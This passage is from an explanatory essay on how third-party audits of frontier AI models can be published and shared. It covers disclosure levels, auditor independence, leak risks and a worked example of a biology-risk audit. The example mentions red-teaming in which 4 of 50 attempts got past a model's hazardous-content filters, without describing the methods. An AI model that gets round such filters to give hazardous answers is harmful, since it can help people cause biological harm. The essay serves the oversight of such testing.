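- Nothing. The developer learns of its weaknesses, but the public doesn't even know that an assessment took place.
- A statement that it took place, with the developer's name, the purpose and the dates. Readers may wrongly take this as a sign that all is well.
- A summary of the scope, the access, the main findings and the recommendations. It is quicker to prepare and exposes less, but readers can't judge the evidence.
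- A detailed report that adds the methods, the evidence and the unresolved questions. Readers can tell strong findings from tentative ones, but the review for sensitive material takes longer.

A summary also creates disputes about what belongs in it. The developer may want to omit a near miss because nobody was hurt, even though it revealed a serious weakness.

An exit clause could also let the developer block publication of the findings, as long as the public still learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. Charnock and colleagues note that this might persuade more companies to take part, but it would let them suppress the reports that the public most needs. The clause is better than a secret veto, since readers would know that a report was missing. A company that used it would invite suspicion that the findings were bad, but might still prefer that to publishing the details.

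They decide against a veto and recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redactions affected their conclusions. Developers could remove only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. Developers would also have to publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations they accept, explain why they reject any important ones, and report on their progress. The public would then get much fuller reports on about the same schedule as California's confidential summaries.

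In a footnote, Charnock and colleagues cite METR's report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as a precedent for editorial control, because METR did not need the companies' approval to publish it. This matches METR's own account, but the companies had already decided which of their non-public facts the report could contain. Charnock and colleagues also write in the footnote that evaluators published without approval in "previous assessments", which is too broad because METR accepted vetoes and approvals in other cases.

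### One biology evaluation and four readers

Alder hires Brook to audit a new model for biological risk, and Brook runs three tests:

- It asks the model 1,000 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. The model scores 61.4%, below the danger mark of 70.0%.
- It asks 60 novices to grow a harmless virus, as a stand-in for a dangerous one. Of the 30 who may use the model, 12 succeed. Of the 30 who may use only the internet, 9 succeed.
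- It tries 50 ways of getting past the filters that block hazardous answers, and 4 of them work.

Four readers want the results: the public, the regulator, a drug company called Elm that uses Alder's model, and Alder's rival Dale. Neither proposal sets out this exact case, and Charnock and colleagues concentrate on risks inside the developer. But their rules on publication, the assurance levels and the customer's version from SOC 2 fit together well:

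| Reader | What they receive | What they don't receive |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The methods, the assurance level, the results of all three tests, Brook's terms of access, and its statement on redactions | The questions, the laboratory protocols, and descriptions of the 4 successful attacks |
| Elm | The public version, the settings that the findings depend on, how often the filters block legitimate research, and what Elm must do to stay safe | The questions, the protocols and the attacks |
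| Regulator | Everything, with the most hazardous protocols readable only in a secure room | Nothing from the report |
| Dale | The public version, and a warning about any attack that probably works on its own model | Alder's settings, methods and trade secrets |

If Brook divides the report into parts under a single root, as before, Elm and the regulator can check that their versions belong to the same report.

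The warning to Dale needs some care. Brundage and colleagues list as a benefit of outside audits that auditors who work for several companies can spread good safeguards from one to another. They also mention the worry that secrets could spread the same way. Brook could describe the attack and the fix without naming Alder, but there are so few developers that Dale might guess which one it was.

If the permitted readers of Elm's version include every customer and prospective customer, Dale can gain access by opening an account. SOC 2 has the same weakness. Alder should either name Elm individually as a permitted reader or keep anything it doesn't want Dale to read out of the customer's version.

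In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues keep one record of each evaluation and display it in two ways, one for researchers and one for people in policy. The record follows an evaluation through design, preparation, testing, publication and later use. Both groups see the same evidence, so nobody has to judge whether a separately written summary matches it.

The method works best when plenty of information is available. For the typical benchmark, Reuel and colleagues found only 10.7% of the documentation their system looks for. They also leave commitments made before a test to separate registration systems, because their cards rely mainly on what people have already published. A card for Brook's audit should therefore link to the register where Brook recorded its danger mark. It should also show the recipients of each part, the release dates, whether Brook withheld any tests, and the root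 *R*. The cards have an optional field for whether a benchmark is still in use. Brook could use this field to announce that it has retired its questions, so that readers know when to expect their publication.

### Summaries that are accurate and misleading

Alder might want to publish a single sentence about the novices: "The trial found no statistically significant benefit from using the model." That is true. With the model 40% succeeded, and without it 30%, a difference of 10 percentage points. The uncertainty in that difference, as a standard error, is:

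√(0.4 × 0.6 / 30 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.12

A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 14 points of harm to 34 points of benefit. The trial's results are consistent both with a model that has no effect and with one that more than doubles a novice's chance of success. Brook shouldn't certify the sentence as fair unless Alder adds the interval or says plainly that the trial was too small to settle the question.

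Publishing the numbers, as in the table, is a better safeguard than certification. The figures 12 of 30 and 9 of 30 would not help anyone grow a virus, and any statistician could recognise the problem from them. Certification is still useful for the parts that must stay secret, such as whether the 4 successful attacks were easy enough for an amateur.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the company

Brook may certify the sentence anyway if it wants Alder's business next year. Accountants have the same conflict of interest when they write SOC 2 reports. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. They want an auditor's payment never to depend on its findings, but acknowledge that this isn't enough, because the auditor can still worry about losing access or the next contract.

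Some professions limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, typically to 10 or 15%. There are few leading AI developers, and even an auditor with five equal clients gets 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit or other kinds of work.

They also list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy, and large customers as other possible sources of money. They recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence about which works best, but they want progress by the end of 2026. At level 3, they would require someone other than the audited company to provide the money.

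Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if an audit is wrong, but their loss stops at the limit of the policy. They therefore have less reason to care whether an accident would kill a hundred people or a million. A levy or a public fund would suit biological risks better, particularly if someone other than Alder also chose the auditor. The auditor would still depend on being given access, a problem that affects even METR, an evaluator that usually isn't paid by the companies it reviews.

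### Recipients who leak or stay silent

Each additional recipient is another possible source of a leak. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, checks on material before it leaves the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners similarly have to wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised. But a developer that controls the evaluators' notes can make it harder for them to support a critical finding later. Charnock and colleagues suggest leaving the notes with a neutral party, which is a reasonable compromise.

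A recipient may also be forced to disclose a report. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and Charnock and colleagues use the case to explain why companies hesitate to share such documents. They suggest that evaluators agree to warn the developer of any such demand, where the law allows it, and ask the court to keep the material confidential. The safest course for the laboratory protocols in Brook's report is to give copies only to those who need them.

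It is harder to prevent recipients from ignoring a report or keeping quiet about it. Alder's board could read that 4 attacks worked and do nothing, and the regulator could file the report unread. Elm may have promised not to discuss its version with anyone. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government in particularly serious cases. This helps only if the people at each stage act on what they read.

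Deadlines would make inaction visible. Alder could have 30 days to publish its response to each recommendation. The regulator could have 60 days to note on its signed receipt whether it wanted changes, leaving out its reasons if publishing them would be hazardous.
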